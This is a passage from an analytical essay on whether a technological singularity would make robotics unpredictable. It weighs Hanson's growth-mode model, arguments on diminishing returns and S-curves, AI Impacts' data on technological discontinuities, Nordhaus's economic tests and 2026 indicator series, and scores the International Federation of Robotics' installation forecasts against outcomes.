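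Bostrom argued in 1998 that people would build the first superintelligence and could choose its values. A forecaster could list the values influential people are likely to hold at the time, and expect the world to settle into a state that satisfies one of them. He thought a machine would get unintended values only if its builders made a serious mistake. That now looks too optimistic, because researchers still don't know how to give a machine exactly the goals they intend. Bostrom also admitted that forecasters might know a superintelligence's goal and still be unable to predict much about the result. For example, they might know that its goal was to maximize pleasure, but not what arrangement of matter would do so.

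His other answer needs less information. If many independent agents compete, economic reasoning predicts some of their behaviour whatever their final goals are. For example, a robot factory that spends twice as much on each robot as its rivals will lose orders, whether its owner wants money or fame. Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument that an observer who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could infer that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. But the argument from competition would fail if a superintelligence had no rivals.

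Chess is also easier to predict than the wider world, where a smarter mind may find actions that nobody has listed. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. So people can make fairly precise predictions about narrow tasks with known goals, but only much vaguer ones about a general agent with unknown goals.

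### Hanson's numerical forecast of a singularity

Hanson also made his own forecast in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). The paper models two million years of economic history as a series of growth modes, which are periods in which output doubles at a fixed interval. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, he was the first to look at economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

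Nobody recorded the output of foragers, so the figures are indirect. The economic historian Brad De Long estimated ancient output from population, which he could do because most people lived near subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest of these figures with newer population estimates based partly on genetics, which gave him 54 data points.

He preferred a version of the model that allows the change from one mode to another to be sudden or gradual. If x is the output of the old economy and y the output of the new one, total output is

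C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. When a is large, C is close to whichever of x and y is bigger, so growth switches abruptly from the old rate to the new one. When a is close to 0, the switch is slow. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and a = 0.094 for industry. Hanson interpreted this to mean that farming competed with foraging for land and labour, while farming and industry improved each other.

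In 2008 he presented simpler figures in an article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*. The table compares the two sets.

| Economy | Doubling time in the paper | Speed-up over the previous economy | Doubling time in the 2008 article | Speed-up over the previous economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 246 times | 900 years | about 250 times |
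| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144 times | 15 years | 60 times |
| Next mode (projected) | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | assumed similar to earlier ones | a week to a month | assumed 60 to 250 times |

The projection assumes that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the economy's current doubling time of 6.3 years by the earlier speed-up factors of 246 and 144 gives new doubling times of about nine and 16 days. A third comparison, with the growth of animal brains before humans, gives a figure between these. This is a numerical forecast of a singularity, since an economy that doubles every two weeks would grow by a factor of about 67 million in a year. Making such a forecast is inconsistent with claiming that a singularity is a horizon beyond which we can't predict.

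The 2008 range of "a week to a month" doesn't follow from the figures beside it. Speeding up a 15-year doubling time by a factor of 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. Starting from the older figure of 6.3 years gives a result close to the 2008 range.

Hanson also gave a reason growth might speed up. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a technology that replaced human labour would affect nearly everything. Raising and training a worker takes decades, but a factory could copy a trained machine mind very quickly. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a similar mechanism in standard growth models. If machines can do the work of people, more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital.

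### How much the growth modes can tell us

The model rests on only two past transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Even if the speed-ups at each transition are independent draws from the same distribution, which is a generous assumption, the next one has only a one in three chance of falling between the first two. Counting the earlier change from brain growth to foraging raises that chance to one in two. Hanson called the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks a "remarkably precise estimate", but it is narrow mostly because it is based on so few cases.

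The forecast also depends on the form of the model. When Hanson used a plain sum of four exponentials, which fitted the data almost as well, the next doubling time was about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years, depending on which past transition he used as the guide. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson gave a range of one month to four years.

The model's dates for the next transition are less reliable. Hanson's two versions put it anywhere from 1963 to 2162, depending on how he counted past doublings, and some of those dates had already passed when he wrote. In *Is a singularity just around the corner*, published the same month as the message, Hanson (1998) used a different model and suggested roughly another century and a half. A reader of his later blog post *Testing My Growth Model* objected that "within a century or so" was hardly a prediction, since most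 people who heard it would die before they could check it.

Hanson tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1900 and comparing its forecast for 2000 with what happened. The sum of exponentials gave growth by a factor of 35, close to the actual 37. His preferred version gave only 22, mainly because it put the transition to industry about 40 years too late. He concluded that the model was better at estimating growth rates than dates. The test was not quite fair, because he chose the form of the model after seeing the twentieth century.

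The years since 2000 are a fairer test, and the preferred version has done badly on it. When the old and new economies are the same size, the formula makes total output grow at the average of their two rates. The fit puts that moment in 2020, so world output should by then have been doubling every 12.5 years. From 2000 to 2019, the same equation gives growth by a factor of about 2.7, and a steady 15-year doubling time would give 2.4. World output only roughly doubled, after adjusting for differences in prices between countries.

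None of this tests the boldest part of the forecast, which is that a new mode will arrive and will be over a hundred times faster. That can only be checked against an earlier transition. Imagine a forecaster in 1700 who knew Hanson's method and his figures for foraging and farming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by 246, the speedup from foraging to farming, would have given a next doubling time of 3.7 years. The real figure was 6.3 or 15 years, depending on which of Hanson's estimates is right. That is a large error, but far smaller than the error from extending the farming trend, which would have given 909 years. The forecaster would still have got the timing wrong. Foraging had lasted for about nine doublings of output, and nine doublings at the farming rate would have lasted until after the year 3200, more than a thousand years too late.

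One success of this kind is weak evidence, especially because the method was devised long after the event. Hanson's model also requires fairly steady growth throughout the foraging era. His blog post cites archaeological finds of gradual change as support, but other archaeological evidence suggests that many populations stayed flat for thousands of years before farming, or rose and fell with the climate.

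David Roodman, who built a rival model of the same history, raised a statistical problem with Hanson's model in the discussion of researcher Ben Garfinkel's review, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Hanson measured how far his curve was from the data, but did not say how large the errors should be, or how closely related to one another, if the model were true. Without that, nobody can calculate how strongly the data favour his model over another. Roodman was still open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, though he knew of no simple theory that would produce them.

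He also noticed that Hanson had projected only the next growth mode. If a mode with a two-week doubling time lasted for ten doublings, it would be over in five months, and another speed-up of 150 times would cut the doubling time to about two hours. Hanson himself thought growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most. Forecasters therefore can't learn much from the model about the world after the next mode, even if it is right about that mode.

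### What this means for robots

Hanson's 2008 article shows that economic reasoning can yield predictions beyond a growth rate. He predicted that an economy of machine workers would train a few of them intensively and copy the best, and that most income would go to the owners of land and machines. He also expected fast growth to favour local production. If the economy doubled every month, interest rates would be similarly high, and goods that spent 20 days on a ship would need to sell for about 59% more to cover the cost of the delay.

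These conclusions follow from workers being cheap and copyable, whatever their design. Hanson thought the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century was to scan a human brain and simulate it. Today's most capable AI systems instead learn from large amounts of data. His guess has done poorly so far, but that doesn't refute his reasoning about wages or shipping.

Build times are an intermediate case. Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 exchange, argued that a superintelligence would still have to run experiments, wait for the results, and work with slower people and organizations. He expected a "Surge, not a Singularity", unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived first. A lower bound on build time is therefore only as reliable as the list of building methods used to calculate it. Such bounds would matter most if robots built other robots, because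 any delay would recur in each generation.

The table shows how this view applies to robots. Most of the forecasts that still hold are bounds or comparisons, and several depend on a stated condition.

| Question about robots | Can people forecast it? | Basis or obstacle | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much energy does a lifting job need? | Yes, as a minimum | Mechanics: raising 20 kg by 2 metres takes at least 392 joules | Practically nothing, but real robots use much more than the minimum |
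| How much power can a robot get from its own solar panels? | Yes, as a maximum | About 1,000 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of ground at noon under a clear sky | Another source of power |
| How much metal would a large fleet need? | Yes, for a given design | A billion robots with 2 kg of copper each need 2 million tonnes | A design that uses less copper |
| Which of two robots costs more to make? | Often | A robot with two identical arms costs more than the same robot with one | Different production methods or volumes, and subsidies if the question is about prices |
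| How soon could a new factory open? | Yes, as a minimum for a known method | Some steps have to follow others, such as laying foundations before installing machines | A method that skips the slowest steps |
| What will the best robot hand look like? | No, beyond what it might do | A full description would amount to inventing it now | An existing design that only needs cheaper parts |
| Which firms will lead? | No, not far ahead | Leadership depends on inventions, politics and luck | A monopoly over something that every maker needs |
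| In what year will robots do most physical work? | Only as a wide range | Hanson's own dates for the next growth mode are up to two centuries apart | Data from the early part of a transition |

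## The case that ordinary trends will continue, and what the data show

Hanson, Nielsen and Bostrom accepted a singularity, at least for the sake of argument, and asked what people could still know about it. Other critics doubt that the acceleration will happen, or expect it to reach homes and factories so slowly that forecasters will anticipate it. If they are right, forecasters can keep using past trends to predict the future of robotics.

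### Diminishing returns

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, thinks machines will surpass people. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he estimated that this would happen in 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow.

One of Walsh's objections is that a machine could improve itself forever without its intelligence growing beyond a fixed limit. Suppose its first redesign makes it 50% more intelligent, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Its intelligence is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which never exceeds twice its starting level. But the ceiling depends heavily on the ratio between successive gains. If each redesign adds 99% as much as the last, the total approaches 51 times the starting level, and if each adds at least as much as the last, there is no ceiling. Walsh's example shows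 that a ceiling is possible, but it doesn't establish whether self-improving machines would have one.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) looks for evidence of how fast the gains from research shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put in far more money and people. Each unit of research effort achieved about one eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971.

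The chip example also suggests the best reply. Progress continued despite diminishing returns because the effort grew, and AI systems that do research could supply more effort as they improve. Suppose each doubling of their ability also doubles the research they can do:

- If the next doubling needs three times as much research as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down.
- If it needs twice as much, it takes equally long, and growth is exponential.
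- If it needs 1.5 times as much, it takes three quarters as long. When the first doubling takes a year, the whole endless series of doublings would fit into four years.

Research gets harder in all three cases, so diminishing returns alone can't settle the question. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

He has a separate argument about bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Improving AI hardware involves mining, building factories and generating electricity, and it is hard to believe that all of these could become thousands of times faster overnight. This is a strong objection to an intelligence explosion that takes days, but a much weaker defence of ordinary trends, because even a tenfold speed-up in robot design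 would break many of them.

Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), that growth takes less than 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this extreme needs extraordinary evidence, and he finds little. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. As evidence, he said that Alan Turing's design abilities were only somewhat better than an average person's, yet Turing's work led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

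Bostrom argues that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement, and that the difficulty could stay low for a long time. For example, engineers might quickly speed up a simulated human brain by simplifying it. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason to expect them to continue until they produce a superintelligence. He seems right, but the lack of a good argument for an intelligence explosion isn't evidence that growth will stay at its present rate.

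Walsh suggested that intelligence may have a ceiling, and that computing certainly has limits. For some problems, each extra item doubles the work. If fitting parcels into a lorry as well as possible were like this, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more parcels in the same time. Walsh conceded that programs often find good answers without finding the best one, and a robot that nearly fills the lorry is still useful. He saw no reason to think that a ceiling on intelligence lies near the human level, or far above it. Chess programs play far better than the best humans, so in chess, at least, the ceiling wasn't close to the human level.

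### The arguments that have aged worst

Walsh argued that doing a task well differs from getting better at learning, and he considered this one of his strongest arguments. A system that learns to recognize speech doesn't thereby learn to write a better learning algorithm. In 2016 he pointed out that every improvement to deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, had come from human intelligence and not from deep learning itself. Rodney Brooks (2017), a roboticist and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, wrote that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course.

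Brooks's statement is no longer true, and Walsh's argument is weaker than it was. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the 26% estimate, so it needs independent support, which is mixed so far. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI systems, but nobody has shown they can do all of it.

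Results since 2025 have also weakened Thorstad's claim that computing power grows exponentially while performance grows at best linearly. He cites work on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR, a research organization, has since published one. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The figure was about an hour for a leading model of February 2025 and about 12 hours for one released a year later. METR's tasks come mostly from software, and the money and computing power behind the models also grew quickly, so these results don't show that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power.

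His chess example also depends on the scale. In the Elo formula, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, counting draws as half a win. If the player's rating rises in a straight line, the odds of beating an opponent whose rating stays the same therefore rise exponentially. Walsh had already made the general point that exponential growth in intelligence on one scale is a straight line on another.

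### Curves that level off

Many quantities follow an S-curve. They grow exponentially at first, then slow down and approach a ceiling. The usual equation is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and t₀ is the midpoint. A useful fact follows from it. When the curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, it lies the same fraction f below the exponential curve that it resembled at the start. At 5% of the ceiling the gap is only 5%, which errors in the data can easily hide. At half the ceiling, the exponential forecast is twice the true value. Early data therefore tell a forecaster almost nothing about where the ceiling is.

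In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), the physicist Theodore Modis analyzes 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, that he had previously collected from 13 sources. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important, and that each adds more complexity to the world the sooner the next one follows. An exponential curve and an S-curve fit the resulting complexity series about equally well, except at the last point, which the exponential overestimates. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve predicts the next two in about 2033 and 2078. Modis counts no milestones since the internet and concludes that the pace of change has peaked.

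The missing milestones are a problem for anyone who extends the exponential. But Modis uses his own judgment to decide what counts as a milestone, and much of the difference between his curves comes from one data point. Someone else might count the AI systems of the 2020s, but the exponential would still be four milestones short. Modis himself suggests that advances in AI and robotics could form part of the milestone due around 2033, so his S-curve is compatible with major advances in robotics.

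The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who used Modis's milestones in his own book on the singularity, accepts that each technology levels off but argues that another always takes over (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). In his view, the result is a "cascade of S-curves" that together make an exponential. Transistors did replace vacuum tubes in this way, but no law guarantees that a successor will arrive on time. Fisher and Severini also discuss the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and later extended his law of acceleration to thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

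Brooks gives a more recent example in a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review. An iPod costing $400 or less could hold 10 gigabytes of music in 2002, 20 in 2003 and 160 by 2007. Brooks calculated that if capacity had doubled every year, a $400 iPod would have held 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone then held 256. The growth stopped because people could already carry all the music they wanted. A trend can therefore end without reaching a physical limit, so a forecaster has to ask who is paying for it to continue.

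Brooks suspected that progress in AI would also stall, since he regarded the success of deep learning as an isolated event that had taken 30 years. Nine years later, progress has not stalled, but his general warning is still sound, because we can't tell from nine years of growth where any limit lies.

### From the laboratory to the factory floor

Another argument is that the world will change slowly even with rapid progress in AI. Brooks pointed out that a software company can release a new version at almost no cost, while physical machines are expensive and stay in use for decades. The American air force introduced the B-52H bomber in 1961 and expects to fly it until at least 2040. New factories still use a type of machine controller introduced in 1968, and one large manufacturer told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years.

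If industrial robots last 12 years and their total number stays constant, owners replace a twelfth of them each year. Even if every robot sold from tomorrow had a far better control system, only about 42% of robots would have it after five years. The share would be higher if owners could upgrade old robots by software, if they scrapped them early, or if the number of robots grew quickly. A large enough improvement would encourage all three.

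Brooks also objected to stories in which a superintelligence suddenly appears in a world otherwise like ours. He expected less capable machines to come first and people to adapt to them. If so, forecasters will get new data during the transition, as they would in Vinge's soft takeoff. The accuracy of Brooks's own dated predictions is a separate matter from the quality of his reasoning.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the argument furthest, in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. It distinguishes the invention of new methods, the making of useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organizations adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own pace. In slides on the essay, Narayanan gives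 language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as a product built on them. Sudden progress in invention can therefore take decades to affect the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any threshold of capability would have sudden effects.

The history of electric motors supports the view that ordinary trends will continue. Factories had electricity by the 1880s, but American manufacturing gained little productivity from it until the 1920s, because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods that were organized around a central steam engine.

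*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This is a guess about its readers and doesn't show that the essay is wrong. A better reply is that AI might also speed up its own diffusion. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI system might plan the new layout, write the control software and train the staff. People can also start using a chatbot without buying equipment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* page mentions surveys in which the share of workers who use generative AI is climbing towards half, though another survey found a fall. Adoption of this kind is fast, but using a tool is different from reorganizing a business around it, and the economic data so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well.

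### How often long trends have jumped

Forecasters can check the claim that a singularity would change all trends against history. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for past cases in which a technology suddenly leapt ahead. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. For example, a record might stand at 600 units and have been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800 units five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

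The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress in 20 of them, including 39 jumps of at least a century's progress. Many came from patchy early data, so the researchers also judged whether each one clearly departed from the earlier trend. Only 14 of the 39 did, and they occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). Nuclear weapons, for instance, advanced the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress.

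The 32% is best treated as a loose upper limit, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, which is the paper's guess, the figure would be 8%.

For the claim that all trends change together, the more important finding is that each event affected few trends. Ten events produced the 14 large and clear jumps, so at least six of the ten produced only one. When an event did affect several series, they tended to be closely related, such as different measures of the tallest building. No event in the study came close to breaking most of the series at once. Forecasters therefore have no historical example on which to model a singularity, though this isn't strong evidence about one, since a singularity would by definition be unlike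 earlier events.

The frequency of large jumps also varied with the type of measurement. Counting both clear and doubtful cases, jumps of at least a century appeared in 11 of the 16 series about a feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and in three of the eight about basic physical quantities, such as the intensity of the brightest artificial light. They appeared in none of the six series about how well a product did its job, and in only one of the remaining eight, which included measures of whole industries and of society. These samples are small, but they suggest that the record for the best robot hand is more likely to jump than the number of robots in factories.

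Some famous advances had profound effects without a large jump from the earlier trend. Penicillin saved many lives, but US deaths from syphilis never fell ten years ahead of their trend between 1916 and 2015. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* gives the Haber process, which made cheap artificial fertilizer possible, as another example. Chess programs overtook every human player between 1984 and 2018, but their strength never jumped ten years ahead of its trend in that period.

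Growth can also return to its old rate after a jump, in which case the trend hasn't broken. The trend did break after the printing press, when the number of books produced in western Europe began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104. It also broke for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, whose record temperatures rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Whether a series has jumped can depend on the curve a researcher compares it with. AI Impacts found 11 jumps in the tonnage of British warships between 1637 and 1876 when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it assumed hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

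### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) asked what a singularity would look like in national statistics before it arrived. He defined a singularity as a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply, and he used growth of 20% a year as a practical threshold.

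His tests come from a model in which computers and other information equipment keep getting cheaper and better. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use such capital in place of workers. If it is above 1, capital owners receive a growing share of income as capital becomes more plentiful. Growth then speeds up as machines do more of the work.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated monthly, keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests and adds others, such as interest rates and energy use. The table compares Nordhaus's results with the lab's reading of 1 July 2026.

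| Test | What it measures | Nordhaus's result | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing workers with capital | Whether the elasticity of substitution is above 1 | Ambiguous, since estimates were close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth | Whether output per unit of input is growing faster and faster | Failed: growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | No break |
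| Capital's share of income | How much income goes to owners rather than workers | Passed, but would not reach the critical level until about 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital per unit of output | Whether the stock of capital is outgrowing production | Failed: the ratio had been falling slowly | Dropped, because a singularity might eventually lower the ratio |
| Information capital | The share of all capital that consists of computers, software and similar assets | Passed, but more than a century from the critical level | Mild evidence on two measures, strong on a third |
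| Hidden productivity growth | Whether official statistics miss large gains from new technology | Failed: no surge in industries that use the technology | Not tracked yet |

Nordhaus found that two of six results were weakly positive and concluded that a singularity was not near. The Stanford lab finds strong evidence in two of its 12 current indicators, mild evidence in four and nothing unusual in six. It concludes that there is "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

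An indicator that was already rising before 2010 can count as "strong" evidence just by continuing to rise. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, holds it flat from 2010, and simulates the range of values that chance would produce around that level. A reading above 80% of the simulated values counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, two or three of the 12 would reach at least the mild level by chance, but six have done so. The lab describes both of its strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in all business assets, as continuing their historical upward trends, so neither shows a break in trend.

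Productivity is the measure to watch, since it should rise with any technology that does people's work more cheaply. According to Financial Mindset (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend, and his lab's test still shows no break. AI also might not have caused the increase. The economist J. W. Mason argues in Barron's that full employment can raise productivity, because rising wages give firms a reason to use labour more carefully. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that strong wage growth came before the productivity gains of both the 1920s and the 1990s.

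### Six series in 2026

Nordhaus's tests cover the whole economy. Robotics forecasters also need data series more specific to the technology, and recent figures are available for several.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI systems into a Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time. The US Census Bureau surveys firms on whether they use AI, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported the survey's recent figures in August 2026. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated the electricity use of American data centres in a 2024 report. The International Federation of Robotics counts new industrial robots each year.

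| Series | Rate before | Latest rate | Is a trend break visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | About 8 points a year until April 2024 | About 14 points a year, September 2024 to September 2026 | Yes, a speed-up in 2024, with no further break since |
| METR's task length | Doubled about every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 | Doubled every three to four months, from 2024 to spring 2026 | Probably a speed-up around 2024 |
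| US firms using AI | From about 4% to 9%, September 2023 to summer 2025 | From 18% to 22% in eight months, reported in August 2026 | Unclear, because the Census Bureau widened its question in between |
| US labour productivity | 1.4% a year on average over the past decade | About 2.7% in 2025 | Not yet, as of July 2026 |
| Electricity used by US data centres | Almost flat from 2010 to 2016, at about 60 terawatt-hours | About 17% a year from 2016 to 2023, reaching 176 terawatt-hours | Yes, a speed-up from about 2017 |
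| Industrial robots installed worldwide each year | About 13% a year from 2014 to 2021 | About 1% a year from 2021 to 2024, when it was 542,000 | Perhaps a slowdown |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours, and one model had reached that limit by May 2026, so nobody knows whether the series has since sped up or slowed down. Its 196-day figure also includes the recent fast years, so the earlier rate was slower still. Robot installations rebounded strongly in 2021 after the pandemic, and starting from that high point makes the following years look worse.

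The series have not moved together. The two that measure AI sped up in 2024. Data centres began using more electricity several years earlier, well before chatbots became popular. The number of robots installed hardly grew during the years when AI improved fastest. Musk and Altman may be right that a singularity has begun, but if so, it had not sped up robot installations by 2024.

### Why a break in one series may not spread

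A break in one trend affects another only to the extent that the second depends on the first. Suppose programming accounts for 20% of the cost of installing a robot, and AI makes it free. The total cost falls once, by 20%. After that, it falls only as fast as the prices of motors, gears and safety fences. AI may also make those cheaper, but that would require further breaks in their price trends, each with its own causes.

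Data centres are a real example of a fast-growing sector that adds little to total growth. They used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, so growth of 17% a year in their use adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the growth of total use. This is consistent with the Stanford lab's finding that growth in electricity generation has risen slightly at most.

A steady trend in national electricity use can break even if data centres keep growing at the same rate. If they grew at 17% a year for another ten years while all other use stayed the same, they would consume about 18% of the country's electricity and add about three percentage points a year to the growth in total use.

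Nordhaus's model behaves similarly. In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson describes a run in which the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Growth looks fairly ordinary for decades, then leaves the historical range after about 70 years. An economist with data from only the early decades would find no break in the growth figures, but would be wrong to conclude that none was coming.

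Some believers in an intelligence explosion say that economic statistics can't give any warning of one, because the acceleration would start only once machines passed a threshold. If that is right, Nordhaus's tests can detect a slow singularity but not a sudden one. But people who make this argument can't also cite rising investment or productivity as a sign that a singularity is coming.

AI Impacts' figures allow a rough estimate of how far to trust an unbroken trend. Large, clear jumps occurred in each trend about once per thousand years on average, which implies a 2% chance of a jump in a single trend over 20 years. That is probably too low for anything connected with AI today, because the average includes many centuries in which technology hardly changed and excludes gradual trend breaks. Data centres' electricity use, for example, was nearly flat for the six years to 2016, then almost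 tripled over the next seven without a sudden jump. A forecaster who looked only at that series in 2016 would have seen no sign of the increase.

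## How forecasts about robots have fared

Forecasters have long made predictions about robotics for specific dates, and many of those dates have passed. If the field is unpredictable in the measurable sense, these forecasts should score no better than a simple baseline. Forecasters have shown skill at predicting how many robots factories will install. They have done worse at predicting when robots will master a particular task, naming dates that were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. Many forecasts about robots and society were worded too loosely to score.

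### How many robots factories install

Each autumn, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), whose members include robot makers, universities and national associations, publishes its robot count for the previous year and forecasts for the current year and some later years. *How Robots protect the EU in Global Competition*, a set of slides from the IFR's September 2016 press conference, forecast 290,000 robots for 2016, and the actual count was 294,000.

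The table compares seven forecasts of this kind with the outcomes. The last column shows the error from repeating the previous year's figure. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Year | IFR's forecast that autumn | Outcome | IFR's error | Error of "same as last year" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 290,000 | 294,000 | −1% | −14% |
| 2018 | 421,000 | 422,000 | 0% | −10% |
| 2019 | 421,000 | 382,000 | +10% | +11% |
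| 2021 | 435,000 | 517,000 | −16% | −26% |
| 2022 | 570,000 | 553,000 | +3% | −6% |
| 2023 | 590,000 | 541,000 | +9% | +2% |
| 2025 | 575,000 | 603,000 | −5% | −10% |

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR)'s forecasts of the current year's robot installations were off by about 6% on average, while assuming the same number as the year before was off by about 11%. IFR did better partly because it publishes its forecasts in September or October, when factories have already installed most of the year's robots. Assuming no change was still more accurate for 2023, when IFR expected growth but installations fell slightly.

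The outcomes are a little uncertain because IFR sometimes publishes only a growth rate and revises old figures. IFR (2018) counted 381,000 robots for 2017, but IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) gave almost 400,000 for the same year. That revision is about as large as the average error in the table.

Forecasts for later years are a harder test.

| Published | Year forecast | IFR's forecast | Outcome | IFR's error | Error of "no change" |
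|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2017 | 322,000 | 381,000 | −15% | −33% |
| 2016 | 2018 | 363,000 | 422,000 | −14% | −40% |
| 2016 | 2019 | 414,000 | 382,000 | +8% | −33% |
| 2018 | 2019 | 484,000 | 382,000 | +27% | 0% |
| 2018 | 2020 | 553,000 | 384,000 | +44% | −1% |
| 2018 | 2021 | 630,000 | 517,000 | +22% | −26% |
| 2019 | 2022 | 584,000 | 553,000 | +6% | −24% |
| 2021 | 2024 | 500,000 | 542,000 | −8% | −29% |

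Here IFR's average error was 18%, compared with 23% for a forecast of no change from the last full year. The three forecasts made in 2018 accounted for most of IFR's error. Installations had just risen 30% in a year, and IFR expected them to keep growing by about 14% a year, but they fell in 2019 and hardly changed in 2020.

"No change" is an easy baseline to beat when a series is growing. Another baseline extends the average growth rate of the previous five years. For the four forecasts that reached furthest ahead (2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024), this growth baseline would have missed by 31% on average, compared with 28% for "no change" and 11% for IFR's forecasts. IFR beat the growth baseline in three of the four cases, though this is a small sample. The exception was 2024, when the growth baseline would have been within 2% of the outcome.

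The largest errors followed swings in the economy, and none of them required a breakthrough in what robots could do. In 2018 the robot industry's two biggest groups of customers, carmakers and electronics firms, had a difficult year, and China and the United States were in a trade conflict. Then came the pandemic, followed by a stronger recovery than IFR had allowed for. IFR (2021) expected in October 2021 that yearly installations would reach 500,000 in 2024, but they passed that mark before the end of 2021.

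Individual countries were harder to forecast than the world as a whole. IFR's 2016 forecasts for 2018 were 16% too low for China, 26% too low for Japan and 16% too high for South Korea, while the world total was 14% too low. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the world total, so a forecast for one country needs a wider range than the world figures suggest.

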